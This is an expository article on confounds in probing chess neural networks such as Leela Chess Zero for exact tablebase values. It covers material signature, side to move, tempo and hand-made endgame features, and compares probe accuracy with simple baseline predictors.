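# Material count and other surface features as confounds when probing networks for exact game values

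## Exact values, game networks and probes

In chess, as in any two-player game without chance or hidden information, every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. In chess that result is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw, and it is called the position's exact value, or minimax value. Nobody knows the exact value of most chess positions. But for endings with only a few pieces left, computers have worked it out for every legal arrangement of those pieces and stored the results in databases called endgame tablebases.

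The tables give researchers labels that are certain to be correct, which they can use to study neural networks that play chess well. They can record a network's internal activity on many endgame positions, then train a small model, called a probe, to predict each position's exact value from that activity. If the probe does well, the network may be working out who is winning, or the probe may be picking up simpler features that correlate with the exact value. These features, above all which side has more pieces, can be read off the board without looking a move ahead.

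No published study seems to have run this experiment on tablebase labels with all the necessary controls. The relevant evidence is indirect and comes from tablebase statistics, tests of chess networks against tablebases, and probing studies of other chess concepts.

### How a tablebase gets its values

Write v(s) for the value of a position s to the side to move, meaning the player whose turn it is: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Perfect play then obeys a short rule,

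$$v(s) = \max_{m}\,\bigl(-v(s_m)\bigr),$$

where m runs over the legal moves and s_m is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A checkmated player has value −1 and a stalemated one 0. Applying the rule forwards can go on for ever, since pieces can shuffle back and forth and the same positions return. Tablebase programs therefore work backwards from checkmate, a method known as retrograde analysis.

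The program first lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black. It marks a position as a loss if the side to move is checkmated. Next it marks a position as a win if some move leads to one of those losses, and then as a loss if every move leads to a win for the other side. It repeats these two steps, each time one ply (a single move by one player) further from mate, until it finds nothing new. The positions still unmarked are draws, since neither player can force mate from them.

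Captures and promotions change which pieces are on the board, so the program needs the tables for the resulting endings first. According to *Op1*, a post by the free chess server Lichess about its newest tables, solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn means generating 175 eight-piece endings to allow for every sequence of promotions. Eight endings would be enough if pawns promoted only to queens, but some positions would then get the wrong value, because the right move is occasionally to promote to a lesser piece.

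Each table covers one material signature, the list of pieces on each side without their squares. Ronald de Man's *syzygy1/tb*, the code behind the widely used Syzygy tables, labels king, rook and pawn against king and rook as KRPvKR. Other writers shorten this to KRPKR or put Black's pieces in lower case. The same table also covers the ending with the colours reversed.

Most tables store a distance to the end as well as win, draw or loss. Depth to mate is the number of moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate or to the first capture or promotion that leads to a simpler won ending, whichever comes first. Depth to zeroing also stops at a pawn move that keeps the win. The best move can depend on the measure. For example, taking a rook may convert at once but delay mate by a move. Someone studying a network can also use the distance to separate wins that show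 on the board almost immediately from wins that take sixty moves to appear.

Depth to zeroing is named after the counter used for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Either event resets the counter to zero. The rule turns some wins into draws. In king and two bishops against king and knight, for example, the longest win takes 66 moves to reach its first conversion. Chess players call such a position a "cursed win" for the side that could otherwise force mate and a "blessed loss" for the other side. python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the manual of a programming library, therefore lists five values instead of three, all from the point of view of the side to move: 2 for a win, 1 for a cursed win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a blessed loss and −2 for a loss. (Programmers call such a lookup a "probe",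 which is unrelated to the probes trained on networks.) Anyone who wants three classes has to choose whether to count cursed wins and blessed losses as draws, which follows the fifty-move rule, or as wins and losses, which ignores it.

Syzygy tablebases are complete up to seven pieces, kings included. De Man and Bojun Guo finished the seven-piece tables in 2018. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports 423,836,835,667,331 unique legal seven-piece positions and 18.4 terabytes of storage. There are nearly a hundred times as many eight-piece positions, about 3.8 × 10^16, and the tables for them remain partial. Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put a large set of these tables online in 2025, restricted to positions in which at least one white and one black pawn face each other on the same file. According to Lichess, this set holds only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but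 roughly half of the eight-piece endings that players reach, and full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

For positions the tables don't cover, a researcher has to use chess engines. These find strong moves in any position, but *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that they mostly do so without a guarantee. Exact labels can also come from games other than chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists nine men's morris, awari and checkers among the games that researchers have solved.

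### What a chess network takes in and puts out

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network evaluates one position at a time, and a tree search uses the network's outputs to decide which lines to explore. Probing examines only the network, not the search.

Leela Chess Zero's classic input, according to its *Alphazero Primer*, is a stack of 112 grids, each 8 by 8. Twelve mark where the pieces of each type and colour stand. Similar grids record the previous seven half-moves, and the rest carry information such as castling rights and whose turn it is. Newer versions of the engine allow other formats. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, now part of Leela, that treats the 64 squares as separate items. Each square gets twelve numbers, at most one of them a 1, to mark the piece standing there, and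 another twelve for each of seven earlier positions. The board is always turned to the mover's side, so the input marks pieces as the mover's or the opponent's rather than as white or black. A position taken straight from a tablebase has no earlier moves, so the design repeats the earliest position available in their place.

The numbers then pass through many layers, and the intermediate results at each layer are the network's activations. The network ends in several output heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, the value head estimates the result, and Leela also has a head that estimates how many moves the game has left. In Chessformer, the value head averages the vectors of the 64 squares, passes the average through a hidden layer of 128 units, and produces three numbers, which a softmax turns into the probabilities of a win, draw and loss (W, D and L). Leela Chess Zero's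 *Neural network topology* describes the same three outputs for the older convolutional networks. The search needs a single score, and the simplest one is Q = W − L.

Although these three probabilities look like a tablebase entry, Monroe and colleagues train the value head to predict how games ended, either games between people or games the engine played against itself. Even a perfectly trained head would therefore give the chance that players of that kind win from the position. If they often spoil a theoretical win, a low W is correct for the training task even though perfect play would win. The network also has the same fixed number of layers to evaluate a position whether the win is two moves away or sixty.

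Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on three- and four-piece endings and counted a mistake whenever its move changed the exact value. Without search, their strong network made mistakes in 20,884 (about 0.4%) of 4,733,080 positions with king and pawn against king and pawn. A search of 400 simulations reduced the number to 423. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, used a different selection of endings with up to five pieces and found that Leela's raw policy made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones.

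Rates this low don't establish that the network has learned even approximately exact values, because both studies assess moves, and choosing a move only requires ranking the options. In one position that Haque and colleagues examine, the value head gave 0.3477 after a winning queen move and 0.0067 after a drawing one. That difference was enough for the search to find the win, even though 0.3477 is far from 1, the value of a certain win. In another position, the head gave 0.9144 to a king move that only draws and 0.8501 to one that wins, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the choice. These are single cases, and Haque and colleagues leave measuring how often the value head is wrong across a whole tablebase to future work.

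### How a probe works

Researchers have previously probed chess networks for properties other than exact values. In a 2022 study of AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues used simple probes to read human chess concepts from the network's layers at successive stages of training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that they found the "bishop pair" (having both bishops) most clearly in the middle to late layers, and only late in training. They drew concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of the engine Stockfish 8, as did *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). A program can compute those labels from the position with a formula, whereas an exact-value label summarises every line of play that follows from the position.

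A probe for exact values would go like this. The experimenter picks a set of endgame positions and looks up each one in the tablebase. Each position then goes through the trained network once, with the network's weights frozen and no search, and the experimenter saves the activations at some layer ℓ as a vector h_ℓ(s) of d numbers. A design with one vector per square leaves a choice here: average the 64 vectors, or string them together and have 64 times as many numbers to fit. On part of the positions the experimenter trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector. The usual choice is linear, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives its standard form. With three classes and a constant term added, it reads

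$$\hat{y}(s) = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W h_\ell(s) + b\bigr), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times d},\quad b \in \mathbb{R}^{3}.$$

Each row of the matrix W (not to be confused with the value head's win probability) belongs to one class, say win, draw or loss for the side to move. For each class, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the products and a constant to get a score. The softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b so that the correct class gets a high probability. The relevant accuracy is on positions left out of training. Many chess endgame positions are mirror images of one another, and Haque and colleagues treated such copies as one position. A probe study that did not could end up testing on near-repeats of its training data. Repeating the procedure on each layer shows where in the network the label is easiest to read.

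Linear probes are useful because they can compute so little. A linear probe cannot try out moves, so if it correctly predicts the winner in a position where only calculation can determine the result, that calculation must have happened before the probe.

### The inference and the confound

When a probe predicts the exact value, people want to conclude that the network computes it. "Computes" here refers to value computation, which is processing inside the network that determines the result beyond what surface features give. A surface feature is anything one can read off the board without looking ahead, such as a piece count or the distance between the kings.

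Information alone is not enough to support that conclusion. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that training a probe can be viewed as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property, or how much one reveals about the other. But the position determines the exact value (apart from the fifty-move counter), so any layer from which the board could be reconstructed contains complete information about that value, as does the raw input. The relevant question is whether the network has turned that information into a form a simple probe can use. Even then, as Belinkov stresses, a probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, and the network may not use the property to produce its output.

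*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the separate worry that a strong enough classifier probing a language model may recover the property from surface patterns or memorised examples, even if the model never encoded it. Game networks have a related problem that a weak classifier does not fix. The activations may encode a surface feature that correlates with the label, and the probe may accurately read that feature.

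A surface feature such as material count is a confound in a probing experiment if it correlates with the label in the chosen positions and the probe can read it from the activations. The probe can then score well whether or not the network computes the label. The experimenter can weaken the correlation by choosing different positions.

The most likely confound is material balance, the difference between the two sides' pieces in points, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It is cruder than the material signature. A lone bishop puts its owner three points ahead but can never force mate, while a lone pawn is worth one point and often wins by becoming a queen. Still, material balance predicts results well enough to be useful. When looking up an eight-piece position, the Lichess server first predicts which side is winning, because a correct prediction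 saves a second lookup. It used to base this prediction on material balance, and now uses the balance after a search one ply deep. Hardly anything is left to predict in the most lopsided endings, such as six pieces against a bare king, where revoof calls the outcome "rather obvious".

Material count indicates the result in some chess positions but not in others. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on d1, Black has only a king on e8, and White is to move. White is nine points ahead and can force a win within ten moves. Now suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Material is level, the pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. The player to move must take the king away from its pawn, and so loses the pawn and then the game. If the labels give the result from White's point of view, they change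 with the turn, but if they give it from the point of view of the player to move, both are losses. The choice of labels therefore changes what a probe has to learn.

Getting the first position right is not evidence of value computation, because a probe can do it by counting queens. The second position is a better test because the material count doesn't indicate the winner, although the placement of the kings or the side to move might still reveal the answer. If most test positions resemble the first, a probe can reach high accuracy while getting nearly every position of the second kind wrong.

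## How well material and side to move predict the result

Tablebase statistics directly measure how far material determines the result. *3-5-Man chess data* (Haworth, 2001) lists the percentages of wins, draws and losses for all 146 endings with two to five pieces, separately for White to move and Black to move. The table below shows twelve of them. White has the pieces named first, the lead is White's material balance in points, and all results are from White's point of view.

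| Ending | Lead | White to move: win | draw | loss | Black to move: win | draw | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQK | 9 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 89.68 | 10.32 | 0.00 |
| KBNK | 6 | 99.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 81.90 | 18.10 | 0.00 |
| KNNK | 6 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.00 | <0.01 | >99.99 | 0.00 |
| KQKR | 4 | 99.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 65.51 | 5.83 | 28.66 |
| KRBKR | 3 | 41.21 | 58.74 | 0.05 | 5.07 | 94.08 | 0.85 |
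| KRKB | 2 | 35.12 | 64.88 | 0.00 | 3.23 | 96.77 | 0.00 |
| KPK | 1 | 76.51 | 23.49 | 0.00 | 58.09 | 41.91 | 0.00 |
| KRPKR | 1 | 66.57 | 33.02 | 0.41 | 25.54 | 54.39 | 20.07 |
| KRRKQ | 1 | 58.13 | 36.78 | 5.09 | 11.01 | 36.96 | 52.03 |
| KPKP | 0 | 44.50 | 33.81 | 21.69 | 21.69 | 33.81 | 44.50 |
| KQKQ | 0 | 41.74 | 57.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 57.80 | 41.74 |
| KRKR | 0 | 29.12 | 70.21 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 70.21 | 29.12 |

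These figures don't account for the fifty-move rule, so they include cursed wins as wins. They exclude positions in which the player who has just moved is still in check, but include a few others that no game could reach. A recount can differ slightly depending on how it treats mirror images. *Chess Endgames* (Tamplin and Haworth, 2004) reports that Wirth, who supplied the percentages, counted each set of equivalent positions once, whereas the popular Nalimov tables include some positions twice when both kings stand on the long diagonal. None of this affects the large differences in the table.

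In some endings, material and side to move almost determine the result. A player with king, bishop and knight against a bare king wins 99.51% of positions when it is their turn. In other endings, these features predict the result much less reliably. With rook and pawn against rook, White wins two thirds of the positions with White to move and a quarter of those with Black to move.

A bigger lead doesn't reliably mean more wins. A bishop and knight can force mate against a bare king, but two knights, also worth six points, can't, and practically every position with them is a draw. An extra bishop in a rook ending (KRBKR) wins less often than an extra pawn (KRPKR), though it's worth three times as many points.

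### The accuracy of a predictor that uses only the signature

Let M be the material signature of a position and Y its exact value. A predictor that sees only M can do no better than to output the commonest result for each signature. If p(m) is the share of positions with signature m, and p(y|m) is the share of those positions with result y, its accuracy is

$$A_M = \sum_m p(m)\,\max_y p(y \mid m).$$

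This is also an upper bound for every cruder measure of material, because the signature determines the material balance, the number of pieces and whether there are any pawns. The signature can predict the result much better than the balance does. In a set that is half KBNK and half KNNK, all with White to move, the balance is always six points, so using it is no better than making the best constant guess. That guess is right 50.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for predictions from the signature.

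Accuracy only records whether the top guess was right. The uncertainty that remains once the signature is known is the conditional entropy,

$$H(Y \mid M) = -\sum_m p(m) \sum_y p(y \mid m)\,\log_2 p(y \mid m),$$

measured in bits. It is zero if the signature always settles the result, and log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, if win, draw and loss are equally likely within every signature.

Take three endings from the table, with White to move throughout:

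| Ending | Best guess | Accuracy of that guess | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBNK | win | 99.51% | 0.04 bits |
| KRPKR | win | 66.57% | 0.95 bits |
| KRKR | draw | 70.21% | 0.92 bits |

If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, then

$$A_M = \frac{0.9951 + 0.6657 + 0.7021}{3} \approx 0.788, \qquad H(Y \mid M) \approx \frac{0.04 + 0.95 + 0.92}{3} \approx 0.64 \text{ bits}.$$

For comparison, always guessing "win" would be right 65.1% of the time, and the uncertainty before looking at the material is 0.96 bits. Knowing the signature therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty and adds nearly 14 points of accuracy, without using the positions of the pieces.

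Both numbers depend heavily on the proportions of the three endings:

| Share of KBNK / KRPKR / KRKR | Signature-only accuracy | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 78.8% | 0.64 bits |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 93.3% | 0.22 bits |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 70.2% | 0.86 bits |

The rows differ only in the dataset. A probe with 85% accuracy would be 8 points worse than a lookup by signature on the second dataset and 15 points better on the third. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without the signature-only accuracy on the same positions.

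The weights here are invented because Haworth gives percentages for each ending but not the number of positions. A researcher would count the positions with each material signature in their own dataset. Those counts depend on how the researcher samples positions and on which tables exist. The partial eight-piece tables that Lichess hosts leave out endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn, such as queen, rook, bishop, knight and pawn against pawn. A count of pieces would predict the result best in these one-sided endings.

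### What the side to move adds

In Haworth's table, the most likely result for a given signature often depends on whose turn it is. With two rooks against a queen (KRRKQ), White wins 58% of the positions with White to move, and Black wins 52% of those with Black to move. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, labelled from White's point of view, 34.6% of positions would be wins, 36.9% draws and 28.6% losses. A predictor that sees only the signature does best by always guessing "draw", which is right 36.9% of the time, hardly better than picking one of the three results at random. If it also sees whose turn it is, its accuracy rises to 55.1%.

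Writing T for the side to move, the accuracy becomes

$$A_{M,T} = \sum_{m,t} p(m,t)\,\max_y p(y \mid m,t).$$

Accuracy with both the signature and the side to move, T, can never be lower than with the signature alone, since the predictor could ignore T. For equal numbers of KBNK, KRPKR and KRKR positions, now with each side to move in half of them, it is 73.8%, against 69.0% for the signature alone. All of the gain comes from KRPKR, where the best guess changes from a win to a draw when Black is to move, which raises the accuracy for that ending from 46.1% to 60.5%.

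In KRKR, knowing the side to move doesn't improve accuracy. A draw is the most likely result whoever moves, so the guess stays the same and is right 70.2% of the time. But the side to move still helps predict which player wins if the position isn't a draw, and knowing it reduces the remaining uncertainty from 1.18 to 0.92 bits. Comparing accuracies alone would miss this effect.

If labels are stated from the mover's point of view, as in python-chess, knowing whether White or Black is to move no longer helps predict the result in KRKR. The mover wins 29.12% of positions, draws 70.21% and loses 0.67%, whichever side it is, so the label frequencies already include the effect of having the move. In the KRRKQ dataset, always guessing that the mover wins is correct for 55.1% of positions. In an ending with unequal material, the predictor instead has to distinguish the mover's pieces from the opponent's.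 This is easy for a probe on a network such as Chessformer, whose input marks each piece as the mover's or the opponent's.

Both conventions are valid, but different simple predictors do well under each. The comparison with a probe is fair only if the signature-based predictor uses the same labels as the probe and is also given the side to move.

### Captures and tempo

One much-studied ending has a white rook and a pawn on a2 against a black bishop and a pawn on a3. Müller and Haworth (2013) report in *Rook versus Bishop* that White wins 81% of these positions with White to move but only 39% with Black to move, a difference of 42 percentage points. Without the pawns, the figures are 35% and 3%.

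The simpler cause is an immediate capture. A random arrangement of pieces often leaves one of them where the opponent can capture it without being recaptured, and then the result depends on who moves first. King and queen against king is an example. White wins every position with White to move, so Black loses after any king move that doesn't capture the queen. The 10.32% of positions that Black draws when moving first must therefore be those in which the king can take the queen at once or is stalemated.

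Rook against rook is similar. The side to move wins 29% of positions, even though players regard the ending as a dead draw. According to Haworth's figures for depth to conversion, all of these wins reach a capture or mate within four moves. In queen against rook, likewise, the side with the rook wins 28.66% of positions when it moves first, always within three moves.

In rook and bishop against rook (KRBKR) with White to move, at least 60% of White's wins convert on the first move. *Chess endgames*, by Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth, gives the longest win as 59 moves to conversion but the average as only 1.4. Every win that doesn't convert on the first move takes at least two, so if more than 40% of wins were of that kind, the average would exceed 1.4. White wins 41.21% of all KRBKR positions with White to move, so wins that convert on the first move make up at least about a quarter of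 those positions.

Because of these one-move wins, Bourzutschky and colleagues consider the percentage of won positions a poor description of an ending, as Tamplin and Haworth had before them. They propose multiplying the percentage of decisive positions by the average depth to conversion. King, bishop and knight against king, where White has nothing to capture and needs 24.68 moves on average, scores 2,456. Rook and bishop against rook scores about 58. The first score is more than forty times the second, although the percentage of positions White wins is less than two and a half times as high.

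The other cause is tempo, where a single move's worth of time decides the result even though neither side can capture anything. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a5, and Black has only a king on e6. With White to move, the pawn goes to a6, a7 and a8 and becomes a queen before the black king can reach it. With Black to move, the king goes to d7, c7 and b7 and captures the new queen on a8, leaving a draw. The board and material are the same in both cases, and no capture is possible on the first move. Having the move can also be a disadvantage, as in the ending with locked pawns described earlier, where whoever has to move loses.

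Both causes probably contribute to the gap between 81% and 39%, but Müller and Haworth don't report how much each contributes. Some wins in that ending are not quick captures, since the longest takes 55 moves to reach a conversion. In the same ending without pawns, however, most of the 32-point gap probably comes from positions in which White can take the bishop immediately or win it by a short tactic.

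A probe can benefit from both causes, but they are not equally good evidence of calculation. Spotting an undefended bishop on the same line as a rook requires little more than reading the squares, while judging a pawn race requires counting moves or using a rule in place of the count. Depth to conversion is a first way to separate the two causes. Haworth points out that Wirth's data include the number of positions won in each number of plies, so a reader can subtract the shallow wins from the percentages. This does not isolate tempo perfectly, because a quick promotion also counts as a conversion and a deep win can begin with a threat to capture.

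### Rare draws and the choice of score

Adding up whole tables is also a problem because the three results are not equally common. An informal tally of the counts for each ending in the Syzygy tables puts draws at about 13% of unique seven-piece positions, with about 0.3% being draws because of the fifty-move rule. By revoof's count, 13% is about 55 trillion positions. The percentage is rounded and no publication seems to break it down, but anyone can repeat the sum from the public counts.

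Haworth's smaller tables make a figure as low as 13% plausible. They include 35 endings in which a king and three other pieces face a bare king. With White to move, White wins at least 98% of positions in each of these endings except the one with three bishops, where White wins 74%. The seven-piece endings cover every possible division of the pieces, so they include many more that are this lopsided. Players seldom reach such endings and rarely play on when they do, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to how often seven-piece endings are drawn in real games.

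A predictor that picks the right winner in every decisive seven-piece position but never outputs a draw would be 87% accurate. It would still get every draw wrong, and draws are arguably the most interesting of the three results, since a draw often means that a player with more material can't turn it into a win.

Balanced accuracy reveals the failure. It is the average of the accuracies within each class,

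$$B = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\text{wins correct}}{\text{all wins}} + \frac{\text{draws correct}}{\text{all draws}} + \frac{\text{losses correct}}{\text{all losses}}\right).$$

The predictor above gets every win and loss right but no draws, so its balanced accuracy is 66.7%. Always guessing the same result scores 33.3%, however common that result is.

The error rates of real networks also differ between drawn and won positions. In queen against rook, where draws made up 3.4% of the test positions, Haque and colleagues found that Leela's strong network without search chose a wrong move in 2.01% of the drawn positions and 0.153% of the won ones. The error rate on draws was thirteen times as high, but draws were so rare that it could have little effect on the average. These are errors in choosing moves, and the test included only positions in which a wrong move could change the result. Still,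 a probe trained on the same ending would have few drawn examples and could do badly on them with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

When one class is tiny, balanced accuracy depends heavily on a few positions. In the dataset with equal numbers of KBNK, KRPKR and KRKR positions and White always to move, the signature-only predictor is right 78.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50.9% because it never predicts a loss. Losses are just 0.36% of the positions, so 36 positions in a test set of 10,000 determine a third of the score, and a few lucky guesses can change it noticeably.

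A predictor built to maximise balanced accuracy also behaves differently from one built to maximise accuracy. For each signature it should choose the result that is most over-represented there compared with the dataset as a whole, which gives

$$B_M = \frac{1}{3}\sum_m p(m)\,\max_y \frac{p(y \mid m)}{p(y)}.$$

In the same dataset, this means calling every KRPKR position a loss, although White loses only 0.41% of them. This raises balanced accuracy from 50.9% to 52.2% but cuts ordinary accuracy from 78.8% to 56.7%. Anyone reporting a probe's balanced accuracy should compare it with this ceiling, not with the balanced accuracy of a predictor designed for a different score. Choosing positions so that no class is this rare would also be sensible.

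Log loss avoids the choice of a single best guess altogether. If a probe gives probability q_i to the correct result of position i, its log loss over N positions is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q_i.$$

A probe that assigns 1% probability to the correct result has a log loss of 6.6 bits on that position. If it did this for every draw in a dataset with 13% draws, and was nearly certain and correct everywhere else, its average loss would be about 0.86 bits despite 87% accuracy.

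The lowest expected log loss achievable from the signature alone is H(Y|M), the uncertainty calculated above. A predictor reaches it by outputting the true shares of wins, draws and losses for each signature. In the equal mix with White to move, this minimum is 0.64 bits, so a probe that scores clearly below 0.64 on a large set of unseen positions from the same mix must be using something besides material. But a probe that reads useful information from the network can still score worse than 0.64 if its probabilities are badly scaled, because log loss also penalizes overconfidence. It therefore helps to report accuracy within each class alongside log loss, and to adjust the scale of the probabilities on separate data before the final test.

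## How well king placement and other simple features predict the result when material is fixed

A probe that uses more than material could still be relying on simple features. Even if every position in a dataset has the same pieces and the same side to move, where the pieces stand can reveal the result.

### King and pawn against king

Chess players have long had rules for this ending (KPK). The rule of the square covers a pawn that runs for promotion without help from its king. Let n be the number of moves the pawn needs to promote, and d the number of moves the black king needs to reach the promotion square. Black catches the pawn if

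$$d \le n \ \text{(White to move)}, \qquad d \le n + 1 \ \text{(Black to move)}.$$

The squares with d ≤ n form a square on the board with the pawn on one edge, hence the name. In the earlier example of a white pawn on a5 and a black king on e6, n is 3 and d is 4, so the result depends on whose turn it is.

When the pawn can't outrun the black king, its own king has to clear the way. For a pawn that hasn't passed the fourth rank, the key squares are the three squares two ranks ahead of it, so a pawn on e4 has d6, e6 and f6. For a pawn on the fifth or sixth rank, the three squares one rank ahead are also key squares. If the white king reaches a key square and Black can't take the pawn immediately, White wins regardless of who is to move.

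The opposition often determines whether the white king reaches a key square. Two kings are in opposition when they face each other with one square between them, and the player to move must give way. With a white king on e5, a white pawn on e4 and a black king on e7, Black to move loses because the white king reaches a key square. With White to move, the black king can keep blocking it and the game is a draw.

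Rook pawns, those on the a- and h-files, are an exception. An a-pawn has only one key square, b7, wherever the pawn stands, because once the black king reaches the corner, White can't drive it out without stalemate.

The rules for key squares and the pawn's file depend only on where the pieces stand. The side to move shifts the rule of the square by one step and reverses the effect of the opposition, but in a dataset with only Black to move, these two rules also depend only on where the pieces stand.

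*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) gives counts that show how well these rules predict the result. With Black to move and the pawn on the left half of the board (the right half is a mirror image), White wins 48,795 of the 83,622 legal positions, or 58.4%. In 36,958 positions the pawn can run, meaning that it can promote safely without its king moving. A predictor that answers "win" in those positions and "draw" in all the others is right 85.8% of the time, 27 points better than always guessing "win". Shapiro's test for a running pawn goes slightly beyond the rule of the square, since it also allows for stalemates and for squares that the white king guards.

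Among the remaining positions, White wins only 25.4%, and here the key squares and the opposition matter most. The pawn's file alone predicts almost nothing. White wins 58.9% of positions with a rook pawn and 58.2% of the others, even though rook pawns are known for producing draws. This drawing tendency is probably offset because the black king is on average further from a pawn on the edge, so the pawn outruns it more often. A feature that predicts nothing alone can therefore still help predict the result when combined with others.

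Leaving out quick wins does not remove these shortcuts either. A running pawn can need five moves to promote, but two distances and the side to move are enough to determine the result. The longest win in Shapiro's count takes 19 moves and starts with the white king on h3, the pawn on b2 and the black king on h5. The kings are in opposition with Black to move, which can be seen without calculating any of those moves.

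Simple patterns can determine the result throughout the ending. Shapiro trained decision trees, which classify a position through a series of tests, on 32 attributes such as "the black king can immediately take the pawn". The trees classified all 83,622 positions correctly. The training labels came from the same database, so this shows that the attributes are sufficient but doesn't show that the trees would generalise. Shapiro also describes a 1977 program by D. Beal that classified the ending correctly with a table of 48 rules and without generating any moves, whereas an earlier search-based program was about 98% accurate.

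Shapiro found a small class of positions that the separate rules missed. In one of them, Black can stop the pawn from running or keep the white king away from the key squares, but no single move does both. He had to add an attribute for this conflict between threats. Such positions would be more informative in a probing experiment than the thousands in which the pawn just runs.

### Hand-made attributes in other endings

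The computer scientist Ross Quinlan began experiments of this kind in the 1970s with rook against knight. His program ID3 built decision trees from examples to predict whether the side with the knight was lost within a given number of plies, such as two or three. One of the problems had 647 cases described by seven attributes, four with three possible values and three with two. Distances were coarse. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King-Knight)* lists the distance from the black king to the knight as 1, 2 or more than 2. The trees for both the two-ply and the three-ply task made no errors. But the labels cover only short tactics, so this result is weak evidence of how well the same attributes would predict a win that takes twenty moves.

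Shapiro's second ending was harder. White, to move, has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against Black's king and rook. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions, or 61.9%. Positions are labelled only "won" or "not won" for White, so the labels don't separate draws from losses.

Machine-learning researchers know this work as the dataset *Chess (King-Rook vs. King-Pawn)* (Shapiro, 1983), which has 3,196 rows and 36 attributes, although the header on the dataset's page lists 35. Each row is a distinct combination of attribute values and can represent anywhere from a handful of positions to thousands, so accuracy on the dataset can differ greatly from accuracy on the ending itself. A comment on the page also gives the pawn to Black, but in the thesis it belongs to White.

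Shapiro built the classifier from 325 examples supplied by chess players, without a tablebase. When he later checked it against a complete database, it was wrong in only 15 positions, and he corrected those in two hours. It would be a mistake to conclude that surface features predict this ending almost perfectly, because many of the attributes already contain some look-ahead:

| Attribute | Question | What answering it takes | Positions it settles |
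|---|---|---|---|
| bxqsq | Does a black piece control a8? | reading the board | 36,081 |
| rimmx | Can White safely take the rook? | one move and the reply | 21,391 |
| r2ar8 | Can the rook safely reach the a-file or the eighth rank? | one move | 9,696 |
| mulch | Can Black usefully give another check? | several moves | 552 |
| reskr | Can the rook alone renew a double attack that White has parried? | several moves | 73 |
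| skach | Can Black skewer the white king after one or more checks? | several moves | 6 |

A skewer attacks a piece that has to move, exposing the piece behind it, which here is the newly promoted queen. The tests run in a fixed order, so each count includes only positions that earlier tests did not decide.

From the counts, we can also tell that a much simpler predictor would be right in at least 165,906 positions (79.1%), 17 percentage points above the best constant guess. It answers "not won" if White can't safely take the rook and a black piece controls a8, and "won" otherwise. One of these conditions can be checked without look-ahead, and the other needs very little. The attributes that require following Black's threats through several moves determine the result in few positions, but a classifier without them would not be exact.

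The third well-known dataset, *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)* (Bain and van Hoff, 1994), lists 28,056 positions with Black to move and gives only the file and rank of each piece. Of these positions, 2,796 are draws, so always answering "White wins" is 90.0% accurate. Bain and van Hoff don't guarantee that the database is correct, but its class counts match those of an earlier one.

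In king and rook against king, every draw occurs because Black is stalemated or can capture an undefended rook. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, recomputed the ending without removing mirror images and found 22,244 such draws among the 223,944 positions with the lone king to move, or 9.9%. Apart from the stalemates, a position is drawn exactly when the black king stands next to the rook and the white king doesn't. Even 100% accuracy at separating wins from draws in this ending is therefore almost no evidence that the probed network computes game values.

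Predicting how long the win takes is much harder. Bain and van Hoff's labels distinguish draws from wins in 0 to 16 moves, and the most common class, 14 moves, makes up only 16.2% of positions. The file describes the task as demanding for a learner with little background knowledge, although Quinlan reported a complete and correct solution with a later program, Foil. The same positions can therefore be a poor test of exact values but a much better test of depth.

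### Parity in Dou Shou Qi

The Chinese game Dou Shou Qi, also called Jungle, provides similar evidence from outside chess. Each player has eight animals of different strengths on a board with nine rows and seven columns. A player wins by moving an animal into the opponent's den or capturing all the opponent's animals. An animal can capture another of equal or lower strength, with a few exceptions.

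van Rijn and Vis (2016), in *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, built tablebases for up to four pieces. The player to move wins 51.8% of the 160,068 two-piece positions, loses 40.3% and draws the rest. They then fitted decision trees to the two-piece endings, grouped by the pieces involved, so the trees could not profit from differences in material between groups. The features included which player is closer to the opposing den, whether a piece can get there unopposed, and the distance between the two pieces. With these features they could build error-free trees for every two-piece ending. They also show a simpler tree, for a white tiger or lion against a black elephant, that gets 16 positions wrong.

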